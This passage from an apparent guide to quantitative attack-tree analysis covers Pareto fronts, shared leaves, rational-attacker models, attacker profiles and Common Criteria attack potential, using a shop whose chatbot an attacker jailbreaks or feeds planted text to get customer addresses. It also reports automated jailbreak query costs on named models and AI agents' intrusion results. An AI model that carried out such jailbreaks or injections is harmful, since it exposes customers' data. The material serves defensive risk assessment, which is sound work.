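Fila and Widel (2019) point out that single measures are easy to compute but often not enough, for instance when an attacker is short of both money and time. The usual answer is a Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack beats on one measure without being worse on another. At the shop, branch B is cheaper and faster than both branch C and tricking the customer, so the front contains only branch B and the bought login. Switching from branch B to the bought login costs the attacker $1,050 more and saves four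 hours.

The bottom-up algorithm can also produce the front if each node holds a list of cost-and-time pairs instead of a single number. At an OR node, the analyst merges the children's lists. At an AND node, the analyst adds every pair from one child to every pair from the other. After each step, the analyst can discard any pair that another pair beats on one measure and at least matches on the other.

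- "Get the login" has the pairs ($1,000, 8 h) and ($1,600, 1 h). Neither beats the other, so both stay.
- Logging in and asking adds $50 and half an hour to each, which gives branch A the pairs ($1,050, 8.5 h) and ($1,650, 1.5 h).
- Branch B has ($600, 5.5 h) and branch C has ($960, 9 h).
- At the top event, ($600, 5.5 h) beats two of the other three pairs. The remaining pairs are ($600, 5.5 h) and ($1,650, 1.5 h).

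The pair for tricking the customer stays on the list until the last step because no other pair in branch A beats it. The lists can become long. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) constructs a tree with attacker and defender costs in which each added defence doubles the number of points on the front, so ten defences give 1,024 points. Fronts are generally much smaller than this worst case, according to the paper.

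The tree can also list the few cheapest attacks if each node keeps its two or three lowest values instead of only the lowest. For the shop, the two cheapest attacks cost $600 and $960. If branch B, which gives the $600 estimate, turns out to be impossible, the shop already knows that the next cheapest attack costs $960.

### Success probability

The shop's leaf values already include failed tries, assuming the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds. Adjusting them for the chance of success would count the failures twice. Failures that more tries can't fix, such as a customer not opening the chat within 30 days, need a separate probability.

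At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the customer opens the chat in time and a 50% chance that the shop leaves the planted review online for the whole period. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 30%. But in a busy holiday season, customers may use the chat more while the staff who check reviews fall behind. The two events then tend to happen together, and the chance of both is above 30%. If the analyst doesn't know how the events are related, the chance of both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

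The maximum at an OR node gives the chance of success for an attacker who chooses the best option and tries nothing else. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the example of a thief who wants a PIN code. He can steal a notebook, which works 7% of the time, or carry out a two-step attack on the encryption, whose steps work 95% and 1% of the time. The second option succeeds 0.95% of the time, so the better one has a 7% chance. A thief who tries both has a chance of

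1 − (1 − 0.07) × (1 − 0.0095),

or about 7.9%. The difference is small here, but with two independent options that each work half the time, it would be the difference between 50% and 75%.

### When the same leaf appears twice

The bottom-up algorithm can give the wrong cost if one leaf helps with two parts of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs both a customer's address and the order history. A stolen login, *a*, gives him both. A trick *b* gets only the address, and a trick *c* gets only the order history. The tree is

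AND(OR(*a*, *b*), OR(*a*, *c*)).

With invented prices of $6 for *a* and $4 each for *b* and *c*, the cheapest option at each OR node is $4, so the total at the AND node is $8. But the login (*a*) alone satisfies both OR nodes for $6. The analyst misses this by comparing $6 with $4 at each OR node separately, without seeing that a single $6 payment covers both.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with the opposite cause. The shared leaf costs 2 and is the cheapest choice at both OR nodes, so the algorithm counts it twice and gives 4. For costs, both kinds of error make the attack look more expensive than it is, so the system looks safer.

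No leaf appears twice in the shop's tree. Even if the attacker in branch C also had to open an account, the result would be correct, because branches B and C are alternatives and the cheapest attack uses only one of them. The problem arises when an AND node joins two branches that contain the same leaf.

#### Correcting the calculation

For a small tree, the analyst can list every attack path and add up the costs of its leaves, counting each leaf once. In the example, the paths are *a* for $6 and *b* with *c* for $8. This becomes impractical for larger trees. If an attack requires 20 steps and there are two ways to do each one, there are more than a million combinations.

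Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues instead convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart. Each question in it is whether the attacker carries out one particular leaf. For the example, the questions could be:

- Does he carry out *a*? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, go to *b*.
- Does he carry out *b*? If no, the attack fails. If yes, go to *c*.
- Does he carry out *c*? If yes, the attack succeeds. If no, it fails.

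No route through the flowchart has the same question twice, so the attacker never pays for a leaf twice. The calculation starts at the end, where success has a value of $0 and failure has an infinite cost. The value of each question is

min(value after "no", value after "yes" + cost of the leaf).

This gives $4 for *c*, then $4 + $4 = $8 for *b*. For *a*, it correctly gives $6, the smaller of $8 and $6.

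The flowchart can still become too large, because in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, proved that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The flowchart's size also depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard too. According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, though, the flowcharts are often small for real trees.

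They also show how to limit the slow method to the part of the tree that needs it. If a subtree connects to the rest only through its top node, the analyst can calculate its value separately and then treat it as a single leaf. In a tree with one pair of shared leaves, most of the calculation can stay as simple as before.

The bottom-up algorithm gives the right answer for required skill even when leaves are shared, because if a step that needs skill level 3 appears twice, the maximum of 3 and 3 is still 3. It also gives the right answer for a team's elapsed time if the tree has no sequential AND.

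A tree that has both shared leaves and sequential ANDs is harder to analyse. Two nodes might require the same leaves in opposite orders, and an ordinary decision diagram doesn't record order. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues wrote that finding an efficient general method for such trees was an open problem, although slower or more specialised methods existed for some measures. The cost of an attack doesn't depend on the order of its steps, so to calculate cost the analyst can usually replace every sequential AND with a plain one and use the decision diagram.

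### Damage along the way

The calculations so far count an attack as a success only if it reaches the top event. By that standard, a thief who buys a customer's login but never gets the chatbot to answer has failed, though he can still place orders in the customer's name. To include such harm, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, give every node a damage value in addition to the costs on the leaves. An attack's damage is the sum of the values of all the nodes it reaches, whether or not it reaches the top.

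Their small example is a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, or by forcing the door and planting a bomb that destroys a robot. Stopping production does $200,000 of damage, losing the robot adds $100,000, and the broken door adds $10,000. Costs have no unit: 1 for the cyberattack, 2 for the door and 3 for the bomb. Apart from doing nothing, three attacks are on the Pareto front:

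| Attack | Cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forcing the door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Forcing the door and planting the bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

The factory's owner can use this table to find the most damage an attacker with a given budget could do, or the smallest budget that would allow a given amount of damage. The cyberattack alone would stop production, so the second attack isn't an attack path in the usual sense, and a search for the cheapest successful attack would not find it.

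This makes the calculation harder, even in a tree without shared leaves. An attack that looks wasteful at one node may do more damage higher up, so an analyst can't discard it on cost and damage alone. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by also recording whether each attack reaches the current node. They tested the method on a tree for a wireless sensor network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. The tree has 22 leaves, which can be combined in about four million ways. Checking every combination took 34 hours, while the new method took 0.044 seconds.

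When Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga added success probabilities to the panda tree, the front grew to 31 attacks, because trying several alternatives at an OR node now improved the attacker's chances. Every attack included a leak by an insider. This result is more informative about the method than about the pandas, because the probabilities came from another study's ratings of how likely each step was to be detected, and they estimated the damage themselves from the economic value of pandas.

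### Whether the attack is worth attempting

Knowing the cheapest attack doesn't tell the shop whether anyone would bother to carry it out. Schneier compared the cost with the value of the safe's contents. In 2006, Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, added the chance of failure and the risk of punishment. They assume a rational attacker, who chooses the most profitable attack and doesn't attack at all if he expects to lose money. His expected outcome is

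Outcome = −Costs + *p* × (Gains − π) − (1 − *p*) × π₋,

where *p* is the chance of success, π is the average penalty after a success, and π₋ is the average penalty after a failure. Each average penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

In their first example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of gaining $150,000. After a success, the attacker has a 1% chance of a $200,000 penalty, so π is $2,000. After a failure, he has a 10% chance of a $10,000 penalty, so π₋ is $1,000. The expected outcome is

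−$14,000 + 0.1 × $148,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = −$100.

Without the penalties he would expect to gain $1,000, so in this case the risk of punishment is what deters him.

The longer example is a simplified analysis of a real software company, with altered figures. A competitor wants to steal the company's code and release a product first, and doing both would be worth $6 million. The outcomes below count the full amount for the theft alone.

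| Way to steal the code | Cost | Chance of success | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
| Attack over the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | +$4,289 |
| Physical robbery | $101,000 | 45% | +$2,489,000 |

The network attack is by far the cheapest, but it almost never works, so a rational attacker chooses robbery. He must then turn the code into a product, which costs another $1 million, succeeds 90% of the time and carries its own penalties. With this step included, he can still expect to gain $319,000, so the company isn't safe.

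#### Choosing too early at OR nodes

Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the most profitable attack, because it chooses an option at each OR node separately. In an invented example, success is worth $100,000 and the attacker faces no penalties. For one step, the attacker can pay $10,000 for a 50% chance of success or $40,000 for a 90% chance. Taken alone, the first option has an expected outcome of $40,000 and the second has $50,000, so the method chooses the second.

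But the attack also requires another step, which is free and works half the time. The whole attack then earns $5,000 on average with the expensive option and $15,000 with the cheap one. Reliability is worth less when another step may fail, but the calculation at the OR node covers only the steps below it and so leaves this out. In the terms Mauw and Oostdijk used for costs, the AND rule doesn't distribute over the OR rule.

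Finding the best attack for certain requires trying every combination of choices, which means more than a million calculations for a tree with 20 OR nodes that each have two children. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Jürgenson and Willemson replaced the older method's rules with exact ones and proved that the result is never lower than under the old rules, so the older method can make an attack look less profitable than it is. They call the exact calculation's exponential running time a serious drawback.

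#### Attackers who stop after a failure

The 2006 rules also assume that the attacker carries out every step of an AND node, even after one has failed. In the software example, the competitor spends $1 million developing a product from the stolen code, and risks a penalty for using that code, even if the robbery failed. If he stopped after a failed robbery, his expected outcome would be $1,364,000 instead of $319,000, using the same figures.

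The difference can change whether a company is judged safe. Buldas and colleagues consider a protection package that halves the robber's chance of getting the code. By their rules, the attacker would then expect to lose $896,000, so they judge the company safe. But an attacker who stops after a failed robbery would still expect to earn $576,500.

Kordy and colleagues call the earlier approach the parallel model and describe a later serial model, in which the steps are ordered. Niitsoo (2010) showed that for an attacker who pursues goals in a certain organised way, the best expected gain can be calculated in time proportional to the size of the tree. Taking order into account therefore doesn't always make the calculation slower.

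An attacker can save a lot by learning about a system before paying to attack it. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) describes a system that fails if either of its two components fails. Attacking a component costs 10 and works only if that component also has a random fault, which happens half the time. An attacker who has to decide without knowing about the faults pays 20 to attack both and has a 75% chance of success. If he can see the faults first, he has the same chance but pays at most 10, and 7.5 on average. The maximum is the relevant figure for an attacker with a fixed budget and one attempt, and the average for one who attacks many similar systems.

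#### Applying the model to the shop

Suppose one customer's address and order history are worth $800 to the shop's attacker (an invented figure, like the others). The leaf costs include failed tries, so his chance of success is treated as 100%. Branch B then earns him a profit of $200, and the other three attacks lose money. If he also had a 5% chance of a $5,000 penalty, his average penalty would be $250 and branch B would lose him $50. The shop would then be secure against him by the standard of Buldas and colleagues.

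That conclusion depends heavily on the $800 and, like Schneier's cut-off, on the attacker wanting a profit. A former partner trying to find the customer might willingly lose $50, or several thousand, although Buldas and colleagues argue that most attackers' motives can be expressed in money. Assuming a rational attacker gives an upper bound on the attacker's earnings, as Niitsoo argues, because an irrational one only reduces his own gains, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the harm to the customer.

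## How the attacker's skill and tools change the estimate

The figures on the shop's leaves so far are for a skilled attacker who values his time at $100 an hour, and they would be wrong for a different attacker. O'Reilly's handbook *Building Secure Servers with Linux* warns of this in its example tree for stealing a company's customer data. The costs on that tree are for an attacker who hires other people for every step. Burglary is expensive because nobody would risk prison for a small fee, and bribing an administrator is expensive because he could lose his job and get a criminal record. An attacker who can break in himself doesn't pay these fees, and the handbook suggests that time estimates may be more useful for him.

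A fee for hired help covers more than working hours. It also includes the helper's profit and compensation for the risk of being caught. If an analyst prices some leaves as hired work and others as the attacker's own labour, the hired steps look too expensive by comparison. A leaf therefore has no definite cost or time until the analyst has written down an attacker profile, which covers:

- **Skill**, separately for each field the tree involves. Someone who is good at deceiving customers may know little about language models.
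- **Tools** that the attacker already has or could buy.
- **Money** he can spend, which limits his out-of-pocket cost rather than his total cost.
- **Access** at the start, such as an existing account at the shop.
- **Hourly rate**, or what his time is worth to him.

The handbook advises modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic. The tree can usually stay the same, but each type needs its own leaf values.

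### The shop's tree for a novice

Suppose a novice values his time at $20 an hour. He is as good as the skilled attacker at opening accounts and deceiving customers, but he has no experience with language models. He needs 40 hours instead of 4 to get the chatbot to look up the customer's number (leaf B3), and 60 hours instead of 6 to get it to follow planted text (leaf C2). His out-of-pocket costs are the same because he spends the extra hours studying rather than making paid attempts. Like the rest of the example, these figures are invented.

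| Attacker profile | A, by trickery | A, by buying the login | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, $100 an hour | $1,050 | $1,650 | **$600** | $960 |
| Skilled, $20 an hour | $370 | $1,530 | **$160** | $240 |
| Novice, $20 an hour | **$370** | $1,530 | $880 | $1,320 |
| Novice with a $50 tool | $370 | $1,530 | **$150** | $1,320 |

For the novice without a tool, the cheapest path, in bold, moves from branch B to branch A because of the 36 additional hours in branch B. The lower hourly rate doesn't cause the change. In the row for a skilled attacker at $20 an hour, every path is cheaper, but branch B is still the cheapest. A novice who could do the lookup in less than 14.5 hours would still choose branch B.

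The novice's cheapest attack takes 8.5 hours, compared with 5.5 for the skilled attacker's, but it costs $370 instead of $600 because his time is worth less. With the earlier figures of $800 for the customer's data and an average penalty of $250, the skilled attacker would lose $50 on branch B, while the novice would gain $180 by tricking the customer. The shop would therefore be secure only against the skilled attacker.

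#### Buying a tool or hiring help

In the last row of the table, the novice has a $50 tool that cuts the lookup from 40 hours to one. Branch B then costs $150 and takes 2.5 hours. The skilled attacker, at $100 an hour and without the tool, pays four times as much. The novice could pay up to $270 for the tool before trickery became cheaper.

He could also hire a specialist for the lookup alone. At $100 an hour, four hours of work and $20 in expenses come to $420, while doing it himself costs $820. Branch B would fall from $880 to $480, which is still more than trickery costs. A specialist would probably charge more than the usual rate to take part in a crime.

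The analyst can add these options to the tree by turning leaf B3 into an OR node with three children: doing the work by hand for $820, hiring a specialist for $420, and using the tool for $90. The attacker profile determines which options are available. If the tool later becomes free, the analyst only has to change one price.

The analyst should report a result for each profile, not an average. The average of $600 and $370 is $485, but no attack costs either attacker $485. An average would also hide that the two attackers take different paths, which matters to a shop deciding whether to protect its logins or its look-up tool first.

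### Limits on money and time

An attacker may be unable to use the path with the lowest total cost. *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis* (Ingoldsby, 2021) describes pruning, in which the analyst compares what each attack requires with what the attacker has, and removes the attacks that the attacker cannot carry out. In its example, a juvenile delinquent with $50 and limited technical skills could not burgle a house by digging a tunnel.

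A $50 cash limit would leave an attacker at the shop with only branch B, which requires exactly $50. Trickery requires $200 in cash, a stolen login $1,500, and branch C $60. A novice with this limit would have to work for 41.5 hours on an attack with a total cost of $880, because he couldn't raise the cash for the one that costs $370. He couldn't use the tool either, since branch B with the tool requires $100 in cash.

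If one leaf of branch B cost a dollar more, pruning would remove every attack in the tree. Ingoldsby warns that even slight uncertainty about a cost or an attacker's resources can wrongly eliminate an attack. He adds that the method treats each resource separately, whereas a real attacker would consider them together. He still finds pruning useful as a quick first step and says it often removes 75% of the attacks, but he designed software for this kind of analysis and offers no data for that percentage. It seems safest to prune only attacks far beyond the attacker's means.

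Time can rule out attacks in the same way. A novice with ten free hours a week has about 43 hours in the 30 days that the top event allows. This is less than the 63 hours for branch C and barely more than the 41.5 for branch B. Since 41.5 hours is an average that includes failed tries, the novice could easily run out of time on branch B as well.

### Attack potential

Security laboratories have a standard way of rating an attack by the skill and resources it requires. It comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which is also the standard ISO/IEC 18045, describes the method. The evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total is the attack potential, and a higher total means a more demanding attack.

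| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, then 3 more for each of the next three months and 2 more for each of the two after that; over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
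| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attacker needs access for less than a day, "moderate" for less than a month, and "difficult" for a month or more. If he can't get access for long enough, the attack receives no score and counts as impossible. The method's example is a two-week attack on a key that changes every week. An input that takes two weeks to develop could fail the same way if the provider changes the model every week.

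A sum of up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything more Beyond High. If an attack succeeds with fewer points than the product is supposed to withstand, the product fails.

#### Scoring a chatbot leaf

The next table applies the points to the illustrative shop's leaf B3, getting the chatbot to look up another customer's number.

| Factor | Skilled attacker | Novice | Novice with tool |
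|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 hours: 0 | 40 hours over five days: 1 | 1 hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Attack potential** | **7** | **5** | **1** |
| Total cost of the leaf | $420 | $820 | $90 |

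All three sums are in the Basic range, although the costs differ by a factor of nine. The skilled attacker's version scores higher than the novice's but costs about half as much. Attack potential measures what an attack demands, including expertise, whereas a cost estimate assumes the attacker already has the skill. If several combinations of time and expertise would work, Common Criteria uses the least demanding one when rating the use of an attack. Leaf B3 would therefore score 5 before the tool appeared and 1 afterwards.

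The order of the sums depends on how the analyst rates the skilled attacker. If the rating were "proficient" rather than "expert", the attacker's sum would be 4, one point below the novice's. The tool counts as standard equipment because anyone can buy it. If it were hard to get, it might count as specialised, which would raise the last sum from 1 to 5.

#### What adding points assumes

Adding the points assumes that expertise is worth the same amount of time in every attack. Replacing a layman with an expert always adds 6 points, about as much as extending the attack from one day to between one and two months. No fixed number of points can be right for every leaf, because expertise saves 36 hours on leaf B3, while on some other leaf a layman might not succeed in a year.

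Common Criteria says that the factors can replace one another "in varying degrees". It also says that the values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. An evaluator who knows how a product behaves can therefore choose better values. That would be difficult for chatbots at present, because there are few measurements of how long laymen and experts take on the same attack.

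The time scale is also too coarse for many attacks on language models. The AI Security Institute's expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours for another, yet both times score 0. In one of the method's worked examples, an attacker guesses a four-digit code on a terminal that allows 60 tries an hour. Guessing takes about 42 hours on average, and the whole attack scores 1 point. The method rates this attack as less than Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0.

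To find a path's attack potential, an analyst should score the path as a whole instead of adding up the scores of its leaves. If three steps each need an expert in the same field, one expert can do all of them, so the path gets 6 points for expertise instead of the 18 that adding the leaves would give. Common Criteria also cautions that one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so several weaknesses together may deserve a lower rating than each has alone.

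#### Finding an attack and repeating it

Finding an attack takes more work than copying it, so the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) has evaluators assign separate points for finding an attack and for using it, for example after someone has published a script. Evaluators then add the two scores, because the complete attack includes both phases.

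The sum describes the first attacker well but overstates the difficulty for later ones, which matters most when an attack can spread. In a set of slides, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and says that remote attacks are generally of much greater interest than physical ones because devices are now connected. A shop's chatbot is also easy to reach remotely, so the analyst should write two estimates on a leaf such as B3, one for working out the method and one for repeating it. The attacker's profile then determines whether both estimates apply.

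### Time as a function of skill

An older model gives a result in days instead of points. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long attackers of four skill levels would need to break into one component of an industrial control system. The published version of the paper dates from 2006. The model distinguishes three situations:

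1. The attacker has a ready-made exploit, a program or method that uses one of the component's known flaws. He needs one working day on average, whatever his skill.
2. He knows of a flaw but has no exploit for it. He tries the flaws one after another until he finds or writes an exploit that works, at an average of 5.8 days per flaw.
3. None of the known flaws is usable for him, or there are none. He has to wait for a new flaw or discover one himself.

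If the component has *v* known flaws and the attacker has *m* ready-made exploits, the chance that at least one exploit fits is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*vm*/*k*),

where *k* is 9,447, the number of flaws in a public database at the time. Let *s* be the share of flaws for which he can find or write an exploit. The chance that he can't use any of the known flaws is then *u* = (1 − *s*)^*v*, and the expected time is

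*T* = *t*₁*P* + *t*₂(1 − *P*)(1 − *u*) + *t*₃(1 − *P*)*u*,

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the average times for the three situations.

An expert has 450 exploits and can use every flaw, so *u* is zero. If the component has 19 flaws, *P* is about 60%. The expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.9 days.

| Skill level | Ready-made exploits | Share of flaws usable | Days with 19 known flaws | Days with 11 | Days with none |
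|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

The published novice figures for 19 and 11 known flaws appear to be wrong. The formula closely reproduces the other ten figures, but it gives the novice about 34 days with 19 flaws and 51 days with 11, instead of the published 55.5 and 79.1. With 19 known flaws, a novice takes about 12 times as long as an expert by the formula, compared with 19 times by the published figures.

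The formula can also separate the effect of tools from that of skill. If the novice had the expert's 450 exploits but no additional skill, his expected time would fall from 34 days to about 16. He would still be far slower than the expert, because he would struggle whenever none of the exploits fitted.

McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated the model. They chose one working day for the first situation "somewhat arbitrarily", and they based the shares of usable flaws on one team member's assessment of 20 flaws. The novice's 50 exploits match the number on a website of the time, and for the higher numbers they assumed exponential growth with skill. They also assumed that exploits are spread evenly over all flaws, which they call incorrect because attackers are more likely to have exploits for common systems.

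*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) adds time estimates to a graph of the stages of an attack, with different values for each attacker skill level. An analyst can do the same with the leaves of an attack tree.

#### Adapting the model to a chatbot

The three situations also make sense for a chatbot. An attacker may have a published input that works, need to adapt one, or have to develop a new one. But the numbers don't apply to chatbots, because nobody can count a language model's weaknesses the way a scanner counts known software flaws.

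The analyst can still ask how likely each situation is for a given profile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a published method works on leaf B3 and takes the novice one hour. If it fails, he has lost the hour and needs another 40. His expected time is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 41 = 29 hours.

Branch B would then cost him $660 instead of $880. But the 29 hours for the leaf is an average. A novice would either finish in one hour or need about 41, so the analyst should report both cases next to the average. The one-hour case is more worrying for the shop, even though it is less likely.

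### What tools have done in tests

The $50 tool in the example is invented, but published tests give some idea of how automation affects the cost of an attack and the skill it requires.

#### Weak and resistant models

An automated attack replaces most of the attacker's labour with queries, so its cost depends mainly on how many queries it needs to succeed. This number varied widely in Young's test of one attack program on ten models. The table counts all queries, not only those to the target model.

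| Model | Successful requests out of 100 | Total queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 893 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 4,170 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 8,658 | 206 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 24,456 | 314 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 24,301 | 333 |

The total number of queries varied by a factor of 27, and the number per success by a factor of 37. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest success rate, but a success against it took fewer queries than a success against either GPT-OSS model. Of the five models, GPT-OSS 120B would take the most queries for an attacker who wants one success on any request. If the attacker needs an answer to one particular request, the success rate matters more, since the program may stop before it succeeds.

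The whole test cost about $2,400, or 2.5 cents per query. If every query cost the same, a success would cost about 22 cents against Mistral Large 3 and $8, about 37 times as much, against GPT-OSS 120B. Even $8 would deter almost nobody. If a person paid $20 an hour needed half an hour per success, the labour alone would cost $10. These prices are for harmful answers in general, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often its chatbot would reveal an address.

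#### Reusing published attack code

Young downloaded the code for a published attack method called TEMPEST and extended it to work with more models. The original researchers had succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests with three models. Eight months after they published their results, Young reached 96% to 100% on six of his ten models. His runs took 14 days and needed no special hardware.

This suggests that an attacker can save most of the cost of developing a method by waiting for someone else to publish one. None of the ten models was among the original three, so the results show that the method transfers to other models, but not that a provider failed to fix a known problem. The results are from December 2025, and later models may respond differently.

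The test doesn't show that a layman could do the same, because Young is a university researcher who was able to modify the code. He also used a very large model to write the attacks, and he notes that attackers with only smaller models might succeed less often. A profile for someone who reuses published code should therefore include enough programming skill to run it and access to a strong model. The shop's novice with the $50 tool has an easier task because the seller has already done this work.

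#### AI agents in place of specialists

AI agents could reduce the need for skill further, since they can choose and carry out the steps themselves. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures this for conventional intrusion, such as finding and exploiting flaws in websites and programs, but doesn't cover jailbreaks.

The institute estimated how long each task in its test would take a human expert, and then found the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would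 take an expert at least eight hours. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to a statement by the institute in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

Some leaves of an attack tree may therefore no longer need an expert's time. Each model could process at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, which would cost $25 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Eight hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $800. The saving may be smaller for longer attacks. In simulated company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or $1,000 at the same assumed price. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second network in 3 of 10. If every attempt used the full allowance, each success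 would cost about $1,700 on the first network and $3,300 on the second.

These results don't show what a real attack would cost, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the agents started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute's specialists set up the tests, so it is unclear how much help a novice would need. A novice might also have to get past the agent's own safeguards, in which case the leaf's estimate should include the cost of a jailbreak.

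Few of the example shop's leaves would change, because most involve deceiving a customer or getting the chatbot to misbehave. An agent might help with leaf B2 by finding a flaw on the website that reveals customer numbers. It would have more effect on direct attacks on the order database, which are outside the tree's boundary. If an agent brought the cost of such an attack below the $150 that the novice with the tool pays for branch B, the cheapest way to get the customer's address would no longer involve the chatbot.

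## Testing how far the estimates can be trusted

The cheapest attack on the illustrative shop would cost the skilled attacker an estimated $600. Four kinds of error can affect this estimate, and they don't all bias it in the same direction.

| Error | Effect on the calculated cost | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing path | Too high or unchanged, so the shop can only look safer than it is | The chatbot's memory reveals notes about other customers, and the tree has no branch for this |
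| Wrong leaf value | Too high, too low or unchanged | The lookup takes 2 hours, not 4 |
| Wrong combining rule | Depends on the rule | Taking the most expensive leaf of branch B instead of the sum gives $420 |
| Outdated value | Too high, too low or unchanged | The provider changed the model after the test |

A missing step has the opposite effect from a missing path. If the analyst overlooked an identity check that the attacker in branch B had to get past, the cost estimate for that branch would be too low.

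An analyst can find a wrong combining rule without new information by comparing the result with a list of the tree's paths and their costs. Checking the arithmetic doesn't help with the other errors.

Errors in leaf values don't cancel out at an OR node, even if the values are too high as often as too low. Suppose two alternatives actually cost $500 each, and the analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be $400 or $600. The OR node takes the lower estimate, which is $400 in three cases out of four, so the calculated cost averages $450. With more alternatives, the average moves closer to $400. This makes the system look easier to attack than it is, but there is no reason to expect this error to offset the error from a missing path.

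### How accurate expert estimates are

In *Attribute Decoration of Attack-Defense Trees*, Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues (2012) write that analysts typically get their values from "cognitive estimations" (people's judgement) and records of past events. They assigned a range of attributes to an attack-defence tree for a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags, and drew up guidelines for similar assessments. A case study like this can show how to assign values, but testing their accuracy requires comparing them with real attacks.

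#### A comparison with real attacks

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, compared estimates with results from Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise in which a 16-person team attacked networks defended by six other teams. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated how likely attackers would be to get their own code running on a machine over the network under eight combinations of conditions. The researchers could check only one of these combinations against the exercise.

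For that combination, a model based on the experts' answers predicted that 80.5% of attacks would succeed, but only 56 of 169 (33.1%) did. Success rates for individual systems ranged from 5.6% to 77.8%, so the prediction was too high even for the system that was easiest to attack. At the predicted rate, an attacker would need 1.2 tries on average, compared with about three at the measured overall rate and 18 at the rate for the hardest system.

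Part of the difference may come from the survey, which didn't define an attack precisely. If the experts were thinking of repeated attempts on the same system, their estimates were too low, because the attackers broke into all seven systems at least once. The prediction also assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user of the service, but the attackers in the exercise weren't legitimate users of every service. Without that access, the model predicts 52%, still well above 33.1%.

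Neither confidence nor agreement was a good sign of accuracy. The experts were slightly more confident about this combination than about any other, at 3.6 out of 5. All 15 of their estimates were between 50% and 99%, well above the overall rate, although Holm and colleagues consider the experts' general agreement a sign of expertise. The expert who came closest had 13 years of experience and a self-rated competence of 3 out of 5, and many of the others looked better qualified by those measures.

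#### Estimates in hours

Holm and colleagues recommend giving more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. Cooke's classical method does this by first asking the experts questions whose answers the researchers already know. Two related studies used this method to estimate how long a professional tester would need to find a flaw in software.

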